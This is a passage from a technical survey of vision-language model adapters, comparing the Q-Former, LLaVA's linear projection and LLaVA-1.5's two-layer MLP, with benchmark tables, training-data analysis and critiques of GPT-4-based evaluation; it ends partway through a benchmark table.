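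Garg and Bas partly defend the Q-Former. On open-ended questions about photographs, their LLaVA model scored 78.5 without a Q-Former, 77.6 with a frozen one and 80.2 with a trained one. Captioning improved more, from 61.3 without a Q-Former to 72.0 with a frozen one and 75.5 with a trained one. This suggests that a Q-Former needs to adapt to the task, and that the one in MiniGPT-4 may have performed worse than it could have because it was kept frozen. But GPT-4 scored the open-ended answers using captions and object positions, without seeing the photographs. Details that captions tend to omit, which are the kind Yao and colleagues found missing, could therefore hardly affect those scores. LLaVA-UHD v4 later compared adapters under more equal conditions.

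### Where Q-Formers are still in use

Salesforce dropped the Q-Former from its BLIP line. *xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* (2024) replaces it with a resampler like Flamingo's. The BLIP-3 resampler compresses each tile of a large image separately, so larger images get more tokens.

IBM still uses Q-Formers for images, in a form that avoids the loss of spatial order. Its Granite Vision 4.1, released in April 2026, extracts information from tables, charts and forms, for which BLIP-2's 32 tokens would be far too few. The model divides the grid of patches into small windows and applies a Q-Former to each one. According to *Granite4Vision*, a page of the model's software documentation, a setting of 3/8 means that 3×3 queries summarise each window of 8×8 patches. The tokens keep the arrangement of the windows, and larger images produce more of them. The documentation in *granite4 vision*, a part of vLLM, a program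 for running language models, describes eight such adapters. Four take their input from different layers of the image encoder and four from its last layer, and each feeds a different layer of the language model.

Q-Formers are more common in speech models. The survey *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) lists several that use a Q-Former to turn recordings of varying length into a fixed number of tokens. A fixed number would be a handicap for transcription, since longer recordings contain more words. *Granite-speech* (2025) describes a two-layer Q-Former that works on short windows of sound instead, and *Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMS* (2026) builds on a later version of that model to mark who is speaking.

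The speech recogniser in *NLE* (2026) uses an even smaller, single-layer Q-Former to turn each window of 15 sound frames, about a third of a second, into three tokens. Each query starts as the average of five neighbouring frames and then attends to all 15. This combines DeCo's averaging with the Q-Former's attention, and the tokens stay in order. Speech researchers have not settled on the Q-Former either. *Bridging the gap* (2026) tests it as an alternative to a baseline of convolutions and an MLP.

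*SAIL* (2026) applies the idea to spatial audio, where a model has to identify a sound and locate its source. One group of queries attends only to vectors that describe the sound itself, and a second group attends only to vectors that describe its location. Both groups go through the same Q-Former in separate passes, so that the two kinds of information stay in separate tokens.

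## LLaVA: one matrix and instructions written by GPT-4

In April 2023, less than three months after BLIP-2, Liu and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University released LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Its adapter is a single matrix. They left designs like the Q-Former for future work and focused on the training data, which they generated with GPT-4.

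### The matrix

CLIP's ViT-L/14 turns the image into a set of patch vectors Z, and the adapter computes

H = W · Z

where H holds the visual tokens. These go into Vicuna together with the embedded text. With its 4.2 million weights for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, W is about 45 times smaller than the Q-Former.

Each number in a visual token is a weighted sum of the 1024 numbers in one patch vector, with the same weights for every patch. The matrix W therefore can't combine patches, but if its 1024 columns are linearly independent, one can calculate the original patch vectors from the tokens. The Q-Former's output is about a tenth the size of its input, so one can't recover the input from it. Even when LLaVA's tokens keep all the information in the patch vectors, Vicuna may not be able to use all of it.

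The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), which shares an author with the LLaVA paper, calls W a linear projection layer, and *StableLLaVA* (2023) notes that the two-layer MLP only came with LLaVA-1.5. The original LLaVA's scores are therefore evidence about linear projections, not MLPs. Some later accounts get the design wrong; Vo, for example, describes W as a small MLP.

### Two stages of training

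The first stage trains only the matrix W. Liu and colleagues filtered Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a collection of web images with captions, down to 595,000 pairs while trying to keep a wide range of concepts. They ignored noun phrases that occurred fewer than three times and kept at most 100 captions for each very common one. They turned each pair into a one-turn exchange, with a request such as "Describe the image concisely" and the original caption as the answer. One pass over the data took under four hours on eight GPUs.

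The second stage trains W and Vicuna together on the instructions written by GPT-4, at a learning rate 100 times lower than in the first stage. Three passes over the data took under ten hours. CLIP stays frozen throughout.

Both stages use ordinary next-token training with the visual tokens in the context. The loss covers only the answer tokens, including the marker that ends each answer, so the model isn't trained to predict what users will ask. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes every answer.

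### Instructions written without the images

Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, so they described each image to it with captions and bounding boxes. The images were photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people had made both the captions and the boxes. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, given by the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the image's width and height. They instructed GPT-4 to write as if it were looking at the image and to ask only questions with definite answers, and they included a few manually written examples of the format.

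The paper's main example is a photograph of people loading luggage into a car in an underground car park. One caption reads "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." The boxes list three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. From this, GPT-4 wrote three kinds of training text:

- a conversation with short questions and answers, such as what type of vehicle is in the image (a black SUV);
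- a detailed description of where the people, bags and other cars are;
- a reasoning question about the challenges these people face, with an answer about arranging the bags without blocking the driver's view.

Repeating this for about 80,000 images gave 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning items. The whole set is called LLaVA-Instruct-158K.

GPT-4's description of the luggage scene doesn't match the box coordinates very well. One suitcase box lies inside a backpack box and fills about 95% of it, so the annotators probably labelled the same bag twice, but GPT-4 counted two backpacks and two suitcases. It put one of the other cars slightly to the left of the SUV, although the boxes of all three other cars are at the SUV's right edge or beyond it. It also put a backpack near the left rear wheel, although there is no wheel in the captions or the box labels. Someone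 looking at the photograph would be unlikely to make these mistakes. LLaVA trained on such sentences as correct answers, and data written from text can also strengthen a model's language priors.

The reasoning items have a different weakness. The advice about packing would suit almost any photograph of a car and a lot of luggage, so once the model has recognised the scene, Vicuna's general knowledge can supply most of the answer. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues more generally that instruction data derived from text descriptions limits how well models learn fine visual detail. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write its own instruction data.

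### How far the GPT-4 scores can be trusted

To compare training sets, Liu and colleagues built a test of 90 questions about 30 COCO images, using the method that had produced the training data. LLaVA answered from the images, while GPT-4 answered from their captions and boxes. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 to 10, again using the captions and boxes. LLaVA's score is its total as a percentage of GPT-4's total, not the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

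| Data in the second stage | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| No instruction tuning | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

The last row is what one would expect from a system trained only on short web captions. Adding fewer than 9,000 descriptions and reasoning items to the conversations closed more than half of the gap between training on conversations alone and training on the full data.

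However, the table covers only 90 questions, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. If the score on a single question typically lies 25 points from the average, the standard error is 25/√90, or about 2.6 points, for the average of all 90 questions and about 4.6 points for the 30 questions in one column. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the questions come in threes about the same image, or smaller for comparisons between models, because every model answered the same questions. The benefit of instruction tuning is beyond doubt, and the 11-point gap between training on conversations alone and training on the full data is probably real. The three-point gain from adding conversations to the other two kinds of data could be chance.

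GPT-4 wrote the training data, the test questions and the reference answers, and then graded LLaVA's answers. This favors a model that has learned to write like GPT-4, and adding more questions would not fix it. As in Garg and Bas's tests, the judge also could not see the image. If LLaVA had reported two backpacks and two suitcases in the luggage photograph, the judge would have had no reason to mark it down, while a correct detail missing from the captions could have seemed made up.

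A second test, which avoids some of these problems, has 60 questions about 24 varied images, including memes and paintings. GPT-4 judges the answers using long descriptions of the images written by people. LLaVA scored 67.3, BLIP-2 38.1 and OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of Flamingo, 19.1. Over three runs, LLaVA's score for descriptions had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. When GPT-4 marked one fixed set of answers three times, the overall score varied by only 0.3 points. GPT-4 therefore marked consistently, but it could have made the same errors each time, and Liu and colleagues leave its robustness as a judge to future work.

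The choice of judge changes the scores too. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) had three newer models score the same captions of 3D objects, this time with pictures of the objects. One system got 77.8 from the first judge, 73.1 from the second and 69.2 from the third, but all three judges ranked the five systems in the same order. LLaVA's lead over BLIP-2 is therefore more credible than the figure of 85.1.

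### ScienceQA and what the first stage does

ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice school science questions, so its scores don't depend on a judge. Liu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on its 12,726 training questions and tested it on 4,241 others.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patch vectors from before CLIP's last layer | 90.92 |
| Patch vectors from CLIP's last layer | 89.96 |
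| Without the first training stage | 85.81 |

The choice of layer affects about 41 questions, which is close to what chance could produce, but the BLIP-2 paper had already reported the same effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last layer represents more of the image as a whole and less local detail. Skipping the first stage reduces the number of correct answers by about 217, far too many to be chance.

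The test is only partly about images. GPT-4 scored 82.69% overall without seeing any images. On the questions that come with a picture, it scored 70.75% and LLaVA scored 88.00%.

Later work found the first stage much less important. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) describes a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5, whose second stage uses far more data. Skipping the first stage slightly improved the average result and reduced training compute by 20–25%. The two findings are probably compatible. With fewer than 13,000 questions, some without pictures, the matrix has little to learn from, so training it on captions first helps a lot. Several hundred thousand examples can be enough to train it without that first stage.

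Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, looked at what this stage actually teaches. They found that 10–20% of the usual 558,000 captions gave most of the benefit. They then replaced the training with a formula, which they call PORTAL:

W = V_t · diag(σ_t / σ_s) · V_sᵀ  and  b = μ_t − W · μ_s

The columns of V_s are the 512 directions in which the patch vectors vary most, and σ_s is the amount of variation along each. V_t and σ_t are the corresponding quantities for the language model's word embeddings, and μ_s and μ_t are the averages of the patch vectors and word embeddings. The formula maps the most variable image direction to the most variable text direction, and so on down the ranking, then adjusts the spread and adds b to shift the average. It uses no captions, so nothing in it connects a picture of a dog with the word "dog".

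The formula still works. With a linear adapter, a small Llama model and the same second stage, it averaged 44.7 over 16 benchmarks, compared with 39.9 for a matrix trained on captions and 37.6 for a random one. With MLP adapters, it reached 96–106% of the usual result across seven combinations of encoder and language model. In the two combinations where it fell clearly short, the losses were mostly on reading text and charts.

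When the language model trains afterwards, the first stage seems mainly to bring the image vectors into a range that the model can process. The model can learn to connect them with words later, largely through changes to its own weights. *Vision-Flan* (2024) supports this for a LLaVA model with an MLP adapter. Resetting the adapter to its first-stage weights after instruction tuning preserved over 90% of performance on most tests.

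### Why a linear map can work at all

That explanation fails when the language model stays frozen. A frozen model can't adapt to a new kind of vector, so the matrix has to map the image features of a dog to vectors that the model already processes like the word "dog".

Before LLaVA, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen text model with 6 billion parameters. They trained only one linear layer between them, using CC3M captions. They hypothesized that the two kinds of network arrange concepts in similar ways, even though one is trained on images and the other on text.

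A linear map preserves sums, so W(a + b) = Wa + Wb. Suppose the image encoder represents a brown dog roughly as a "dog" vector plus a "brown" vector, and the language model does the same with its own vectors. A matrix that maps each vector to its counterpart will also map brown dogs correctly, even if no training image showed one. If the two networks represented concepts in unrelated ways, a matrix might fit some of its training images, but we would have no reason to expect it to work on new ones.

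Merullo and colleagues compared encoders trained on different amounts of language. The caption score in the table, CIDEr, measures overlap with human-written captions and gives more weight to informative words. The "Right animal" column gives the share of animal photographs whose captions named the animal correctly.

| Image encoder | What it learned from | COCO captions | Right animal | VQAv2, four examples |
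|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | images with text | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3 |
| NF-ResNet-50 | images with category labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2 |
| BEiT | images only | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7 |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4 |
| No image | – | – | – | 37.0 |

BEiT is the most informative case because its training included no text or labels. Its vectors have 1024 numbers and GPT-J's embeddings have 4096, so the matrix had the same shape as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. BEiT's captions were far better than those from random weights, and when they named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one. After extra training on category labels, its caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. The match between the two networks therefore doesn't come only from CLIP's training with text, but it is coarse without some help from language. The encoders also differ in architecture and in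 how many vectors they supply (two for NF-ResNet-50, 196 for BEiT), so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of language.

The question-answering results are much less impressive. With four worked examples in the prompt, CLIP added only about three points to GPT-J's score without an image, and BEiT lowered it. The captioning results may also slightly overstate how well the method works. Merullo and colleagues point out that a model which has recognised a beach may mention a sandcastle because the words often occur together, even if the picture doesn't contain one.

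More recent work has tested how well models perform when only the adapter is trained. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) put a linear adapter between a frozen CLIP and a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The model scored 920 on the perception part of MME, even though its visual tokens came to resemble Gemma's text features only in the later layers. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 832, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,506. A second adapter layer is not clearly an advantage in this setting. In *PaliGemma* (2024), a linear adapter averaged 70.7 and an MLP 69.7 when everything else was frozen in the first stage of training.

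At the other extreme of size, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a 50-million-parameter MLP adapter for a frozen language model of 743 billion parameters. Images raised accuracy from 42.3% to 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard college-level problems, but only from 37.8% to 39.6% on tasks that require comparing several images. They had trained the adapter on single images, and nearly half of the answers to the multi-image tasks were unusable, so the small gain doesn't necessarily reflect a limit of frozen models.

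Vicuna could apparently have stayed frozen in LLaVA for ordinary chat. The tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) report that training only the projection in the second stage was enough for the public demonstration, although it took longer.

### Strawberries and yogurt

LLaVA made one of its mistakes on a photograph of an open fridge with a box of strawberries on the left and a stack of yogurts on the right, at least one of them blueberry. Asked whether the fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, it answered yes. Liu and colleagues comment that the model at times treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognising the strawberries and the yogurt but not how they relate.

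The adapter can't work out such relations because it processes each patch separately, so CLIP's or Vicuna's attention layers have to do it. Vicuna receives the tokens in order, so it should have the information that the strawberries and the yogurt are far apart. But strawberry is a very common yogurt flavour, so Vicuna might have answered yes even without any strawberries in the picture. Covering them up and asking again would help distinguish the two explanations.

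## LLaVA-1.5: what the MLP added and what the data added

The original LLaVA could chat about a picture but did badly on benchmarks that require a one-word answer. It tended to answer yes to yes/no questions because its training data had few of them. In October 2023 largely the same group released LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the projection matrix with a two-layer MLP, raised the image resolution and added training data from existing question-answering datasets. Most of the improvement came from the data, though it's easy to credit the MLP because it then became a standard adapter.

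### The two-layer adapter

LLaVA-1.5's adapter computes

H = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · Z + b₁) + b₂

where Z again holds the patch vectors and H the visual tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, W₁ turns each vector of 1024 numbers into one of 4096, and W₂ maps that to another 4096. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The matrices have 4.2 million and 16.8 million weights. Together that is about 21 million, five times as many as in LLaVA's single matrix but only 0.3% of the language model's.

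Without GELU, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and the second layer would add nothing. With GELU, the adapter can respond to combinations of features. A single matrix can only add its outputs for "brown" and "dog", while an MLP can add something extra when both are present. But the MLP still processes each patch separately, so it can't relate the strawberries to the yogurt either.

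### Where the points came from

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* gives scores for a series of models, each adding one change to the previous one. The second column of numbers below is the gain on MME at each step.

| Change | MME | Gain | GQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA (7B, 224 pixels) | 809.6 | – | – | 25.5 |
| VQAv2 questions | 1197.0 | +387.4 | 47.0 | 27.7 |
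| Format prompt | 1323.8 | +126.8 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| MLP in place of the matrix | 1355.2 | +31.4 | 47.3 | 27.8 |
| Questions on outside knowledge and on text in images | 1377.6 | +22.4 | 50.0 | 29.6 |
| Questions about regions | 1426.5 | +48.9 | 50.3 | 30.8 |
| 336 pixels | 1450 | +23.5 | 51.4 | 30.3 |
| GQA questions | 1469.2 | +19.2 | 62.0 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations | 1510.7 | +41.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
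| 13B language model | 1531.3 | +20.6 | 63.3 | 36.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 701 points on MME. New data and the format prompt account for 646, the MLP for 31 and the higher resolution for about 24. On MM-Vet, which tests free conversation, moving to the larger language model added 5.0 points, nearly as much as the 5.6 from all the earlier changes together.

The size of the first gain reflects MME's scoring as well as the data. MME asks two questions about each image, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and gives extra credit for getting both right. A model that always answers yes scores 500. The original LLaVA was not far above that, so a few tens of thousands of short-answer examples could add hundreds of points without much change in the model's visual ability.

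The order of the changes also affects the gains. The MLP was added third, after the model had learned to give short answers, and the table doesn't include the finished model with a single matrix in place of the MLP. The MLP's effect might be larger or smaller with the region questions and sharper images that were added later. The developers also halved the learning rate of the first training stage when they switched to the MLP. Each row appears to be a single training run with no margin of error, so a gain of 20 or 30 points could be partly luck.

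Gröger and colleagues compared the two adapters more directly, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama and the same instruction data for both. After the usual training on captions, the MLP averaged 41.6 over 16 benchmarks and the linear adapter 39.9. When both started instruction tuning from random weights, the MLP's lead grew to 3.9 points. When both started from the PORTAL formula, the linear adapter was slightly ahead, 44.7 to 44.2, and the MLP's five-point lead on GQA disappeared. The second layer therefore seems to help mainly by making the adapter easier to train, rather than by letting it do something a matrix can't. The comparison used only one small language model, though. *SAISA* (2025) describes a different design, with 32 separate MLPs as its adapter. It performed about as well as LLaVA-1.5 even after its developers replaced those MLPs with linear layers.

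### Format prompts and the one-word "yes"

InstructBLIP had the opposite problem to LLaVA. In an example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper, an image shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car. When a user asked whether this was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, InstructBLIP answered only "yes".

The researchers give two reasons. First, InstructBLIP's training mixed long and short answers, and they argue that prompts of the form "Q: … A: …" don't indicate which kind is wanted, so a model can learn to give short answers to everything. Second, the language model was frozen, so the Q-Former's 32 tokens had to control the answer's length. They suspect that the Q-Former is too small to do this well.

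In LLaVA-1.5's training data, short-answer questions end with a fixed sentence: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Ordinary requests don't have it, so the model can learn when to be brief.

The first reason is plausible, although Dai and colleagues had already put words like "briefly" into some of InstructBLIP's templates. The second is weaker, and the LLaVA-1.5 paper contains evidence against it. After the first training stage, before Vicuna had any visual instruction tuning, the model answered a question about a man's shirt with a full sentence. With the format sentence added, it answered "Yellow." So Vicuna could follow a request about length without that tuning. Iskandar and colleagues go further and conclude that training the language model is unnecessary, based on experiments with models of 3D objects in which training only the adapter was competitive with training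 both for the same amount of compute. They compare an adapter's output to a well-chosen prompt. InstructBLIP's Q-Former may therefore have had plenty of control over length, and learned from its many short-answer datasets to push Vicuna toward brevity whatever the user wanted.

The table doesn't show that format prompts protect long answers. MM-Vet fell by 1.4 points when the developers added the prompt, a drop of about three questions that could easily be chance. The large gain on MME comes partly from matching formats, since the developers put the same sentence after MME's questions.

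The model did learn to follow format instructions that were not in its training data. For VizWiz, the photographs taken by blind people, the prompt included an instruction to reply "Unanswerable" when the image didn't contain enough information. With that instruction, the model gave this reply to 67.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 11.1% without it.

### The 665,000 training examples

LLaVA-1.5's second stage uses about four times as many examples as the original LLaVA's, and most of the new ones come from datasets that other researchers had already published.

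| Type | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | VQAv2 (83K), OCR-VQA (80K), GQA (72K), OK-VQA (9K) | 244K |
| Conversations, descriptions and reasoning written by GPT-4 | LLaVA-Instruct | 158K |
| Regions of the image | Visual Genome (86K), RefCOCO (48K) | 134K |
| Multiple choice | A-OKVQA | 66K |
| Text-only conversations | ShareGPT | 40K |
| One-sentence captions | TextCaps | 22K |

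In the region examples, the model either describes the area inside a given box or writes the coordinates of the box that fits a description. The counts are only a rough guide to how much the model learns from each source, because the developers merged all questions about one image into a single conversation. They also had few multiple-choice questions, so they repeated each one once for every answer option.

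Training on ShareGPT, a text-only collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, changed the model's responses about images. All of the visual instructions are in English, but the ShareGPT conversations are in many languages, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 63.6 on a Chinese translation of MMBench, compared with 56.7 for Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on Chinese visual instructions. But skills don't always transfer so well between tasks. The developers found that a model which correctly answers a question about an object's attribute may still get that attribute wrong when it describes the whole picture.

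Much of this data is redundant. A model trained on a random half of the mixture kept more than 98% of the full model's performance. Its scores didn't drop on MMBench, ScienceQA or POPE (which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image), and scores on these tests stayed steady with as little as 30% of the data. This fits the table above, where the first 83,000 short-answer examples improved performance more than everything added after them. But a random half is still twice the size of LLaVA's original set and has every type of example in the same proportions, so the result doesn't show that one could drop a whole type of data.

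Exact reproductions have since become harder. *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Visual Token Grouping* (2024) reports that many image links had expired, leaving about 624,000 of the 665,000 examples.

### 558,000 captions against 129 million

LLaVA-1.5's adapter was trained on 558,000 image-caption pairs before instruction tuning, while InstructBLIP's Q-Former was trained on 129 million, about 230 times as many. With 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaVA-1.5 still scored higher than InstructBLIP, with 66.8 against 60.5 on ScienceQA's questions with images and 50.0 against 34.5 on VizWiz. LLaVA-1.5's developers question whether vision-language models need large-scale alignment training, since CLIP has already learned from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs.

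The finished models differ in too many ways to settle this. LLaVA-1.5 uses 336-pixel images, for example, while InstructBLIP uses 224-pixel ones. The fifth row of the table is a better comparison, because that version of LLaVA-1.5 also uses 224 pixels and was trained on only a subset of InstructBLIP's instruction datasets. It still beats an InstructBLIP whose language model is about twice as large, by 165 points on MME and 4.0 on MM-Vet, but by only half a point on GQA. Resolution therefore doesn't explain the difference, but other factors might. This version's language model was trainable and received 256 visual tokens, compared with 32 for InstructBLIP's, and the image encoders were also different.

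In *Visual Perception by Large Language Model's Weights*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2024) varied the alignment data and the adapter, and trained the language model each time. The three models below use the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same instruction data.

| Adapter | Alignment pairs | MMBench | MME | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 576 tokens | 558,000 | 64.3 | 1510.7 | 66.8 |
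| MLP, 576 tokens | 30 million | 64.6 | 1470.0 | 67.7 |
| Q-Former, 128 tokens | 30 million | 60.7 | 1241.5 | 67.3 |

The MLP gained no clear benefit from over 50 times as many captions. The captions came from a different collection, so lower quality may have offset the larger number, but the result supports the LLaVA-1.5 developers, at least for MLPs. The MME score fell by 41 points, more than the MLP had added in the earlier table, so small differences on that test deserve little weight.

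The Q-Former did worse even though the language model could adapt to it. Ma and colleagues started it from random weights, and 30 million pairs may not have been enough to train it. The LLaVA-1.5 paper also notes that resamplers converge less efficiently than LLaVA's adapter on comparable amounts of data. BLIP-2's long pretraining may therefore have been necessary.

Skipping the caption stage can lower scores even with an MLP, although the stage is unnecessary at large scale. Gröger and colleagues found that skipping it lowered the average score by 6.5% with Vicuna and CLIP, and by 17.5% with Vicuna and SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google. With CLIP and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the drop was less than 1%. Some pairs of networks probably start with image vectors much closer to the range that the language model can process.

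### Higher resolution and invented details

CLIP's largest input is 336 pixels a side. Its position embeddings cover a fixed grid, and adapting them to a larger one usually takes more training on a large number of image-text pairs. LLaVA-1.5-HD splits the image into 224-pixel tiles to avoid this training.

The system chooses a grid of up to six tiles that keeps as much detail as possible without wasting pixels, for example two by three, or 448 by 672 pixels. It pads the image to fit, runs CLIP on each tile separately and joins the results into one large map. It then discards the vectors that cover only padding and adds a marker at the end of each row to indicate the image's shape directly to the language model. It also includes a shrunken copy of the whole image. With six tiles, the total is about 1,800 visual tokens, compared with 576 in the ordinary model.

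The shrunken copy is important because CLIP encodes each tile separately, so an object that crosses a border is split between tiles. Adding the copy raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1425.8 to 1497.5 on MME and from 31.9 to 35.1 on MM-Vet. LLaVA-UHD v4 later compared slicing with encoding the image whole.

The LLaVA-1.5 paper reports mixed results for the HD version, although it claims improvement on all benchmarks. With the 13-billion-parameter language model, MM-Vet rose from 36.1 to 39.4 and VizWiz from 53.6 to 57.5, but MME fell from 1531.3 to 1500.1 and ScienceQA from 71.6 to 71.0.

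The developers also noticed that the model invented far fewer details in its descriptions at 448 pixels. Errors in the training descriptions, the usual explanation for such hallucinations, don't explain the difference, because they were the same at both resolutions. The developers suggest that correct descriptions can cause hallucinations too. If a training description says that a distant clock shows ten past three, but the clock face is a smudge at the model's resolution, the model can lower its loss only by guessing from the rest of the scene. After enough examples like this, it learns to supply details that it can't see. More detailed descriptions could therefore make a low-resolution model hallucinate more.

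This is a good hypothesis, but there is little evidence for it. The developers don't report how many details the model invented at each resolution, and POPE scores hardly changed, though POPE's questions cover whole objects and not fine details. Higher resolution might also help simply by giving the model more visual detail when it answers, whatever it learned in training. To separate these explanations, one could train a low-resolution model on descriptions without the fine details and check whether it invents less. Higher resolution also can't fix every fault in the data, since some details in GPT-4's descriptions, like the wheel beside the backpack, may not be visible at any resolution.

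## LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and the growth of instruction data

LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 instruction examples and kept its image encoder frozen. Two years later, in September 2025, a group of open-source contributors released LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which still connects an encoder to a language model with a two-layer MLP. It uses 22 million instruction examples, and training changes every weight in the model. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. The developers published the data and training code along with the weights.

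### A new encoder and merged patches

RICE-ViT, the encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, has the same ViT-L design as LLaVA's CLIP encoder, but it was trained on 2.4 billion regions from 450 million images. The training method groups similar regions into clusters and trains the network to match each region, whether an object or a piece of text, to its cluster. RICE-ViT also encodes each patch's row and column by rotating the attention vectors, so it can process images of different sizes and shapes without splitting them into tiles, as LLaVA-1.5-HD does.

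The developers compared vision encoders in LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5, using the same language model and data for each. At 336 pixels, RICE-ViT averaged 56.2 on seven text and document benchmarks, against 52.3 for CLIP, and 70.5 against 67.6 on seven other benchmarks. CLIP was slightly ahead on POPE and RealWorldQA, although the developers claim that RICE-ViT improved every benchmark score.

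The adapter uses patch merging, which joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end and passes the result through the MLP, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL does. A 560-pixel square image has 1,600 patches, which become 400 visual tokens. DeCo also turns four patches into one token, but it averages their vectors. Joining the vectors keeps all their values, so the MLP can treat each of the four patches differently.

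In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) tried a third method in Molmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A small attention layer pools each block of four vectors, using their average as the query. This method averaged 76.9 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 76.1 for joining the vectors, a small difference if each score comes from one training run.

### Training the encoder as well

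LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 trains in three stages:

| Stage | Data | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 captions | Adapter |
| 1.5 ("mid-training") | 85 million new captions | All |
| 2 | 22 million instruction examples, plus the FineVision collection | All |

Mid-training took 3.7 days on 128 GPUs, or about 11,400 GPU-hours. The developers put the training budget at $16,000, which is possible only at a price below about $1.40 per GPU-hour.

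LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 tests how joint training changed the encoder by taking it from a finished 3-billion-parameter model and putting it into the LLaVA-NeXT test system at 560 pixels. The average score on text and document tests was 64.8, up from 61.1 with the original RICE-ViT, and the average on the other tests rose from 70.8 to 73.4. Most of the gain on text came from a few tests. The OCRBench score rose from 60.7 to 73.3, while the DocVQA score fell slightly, from 87.4 to 87.1.

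The improvement carries over to a new adapter and language model, so the encoder itself must have become more useful. But it was also trained on tens of millions of extra images, many of them documents and charts. The developers don't report results for a model trained on the same data with a frozen encoder, which would show how much unfreezing adds.

Deitke and colleagues train all of Molmo's weights from the start, without first training the adapter alone. The encoder's learning rate is about 33 times lower than the adapter's. Adding an adapter-only stage with web captions did not change the benchmark average of 76.9, which is consistent with the Prismatic result for LLaVA-1.5.

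They also replaced CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, and the average fell only to 75.6. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments with frozen networks, the encoder trained only on images did far worse than CLIP. The two sets of experiments used different encoders and adapters, but joint training can probably supply much of the link to language that an image-only encoder lacks.

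### Balancing the 85 million captions

Web collections have huge numbers of pictures of a few common things. The original LLaVA dealt with this by counting noun phrases in captions, but some of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's sources have poor captions or none. The paper therefore used MetaCLIP, an open model similar to CLIP, to compute vectors for all the images and for 500,000 concept names. It assigned each image the concepts with the most similar vectors, then sampled images with weights based on the inverse frequency of those concepts, so an image whose concepts each occur 1,000 times is 1,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose concepts each occur a million times.

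A captioning model, which the developers don't name, then described the selected images, 65 million in English and 20 million in Chinese. In a test with 2 million images, the balanced sample gave better results than a random one on 25 of 27 benchmarks. Increasing the captions from none to 4 million and then to 85 million raised scores on all ten benchmarks tested.

This differs from Ma and colleagues' result, where an MLP model did not clearly improve with 30 million alignment captions. One likely reason is that mid-training changes the whole model. An adapter has few weights and may soon learn all it can from captions, while the encoder and language model can keep learning new objects and words. The two sets of captions also came from different sources.

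### The instruction data and the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL

The developers mention seven categories of instruction data but list eight: captions, charts and tables, code and mathematics, specialised domains, general visual questions, grounding and counting, text reading, and science. Training on these 22 million examples gave about the same results as training on FineVision's 24 million. Training on the merged set of 46 million gave the best results on nearly all of the 16 benchmarks. However, the developers doubled the batch size for the merged set and kept the number of steps the same, so the model trained on it also processed twice as many examples.

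The 8-billion-parameter model beats the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 18 of 27 benchmarks. Its larger leads include ScienceQA (95.0 against 88.8) and MMStar, a general test (67.7 against 62.5). It loses on the other nine:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, question inside the image | 25.2 | 32.8 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 78.4 | 81.7 |
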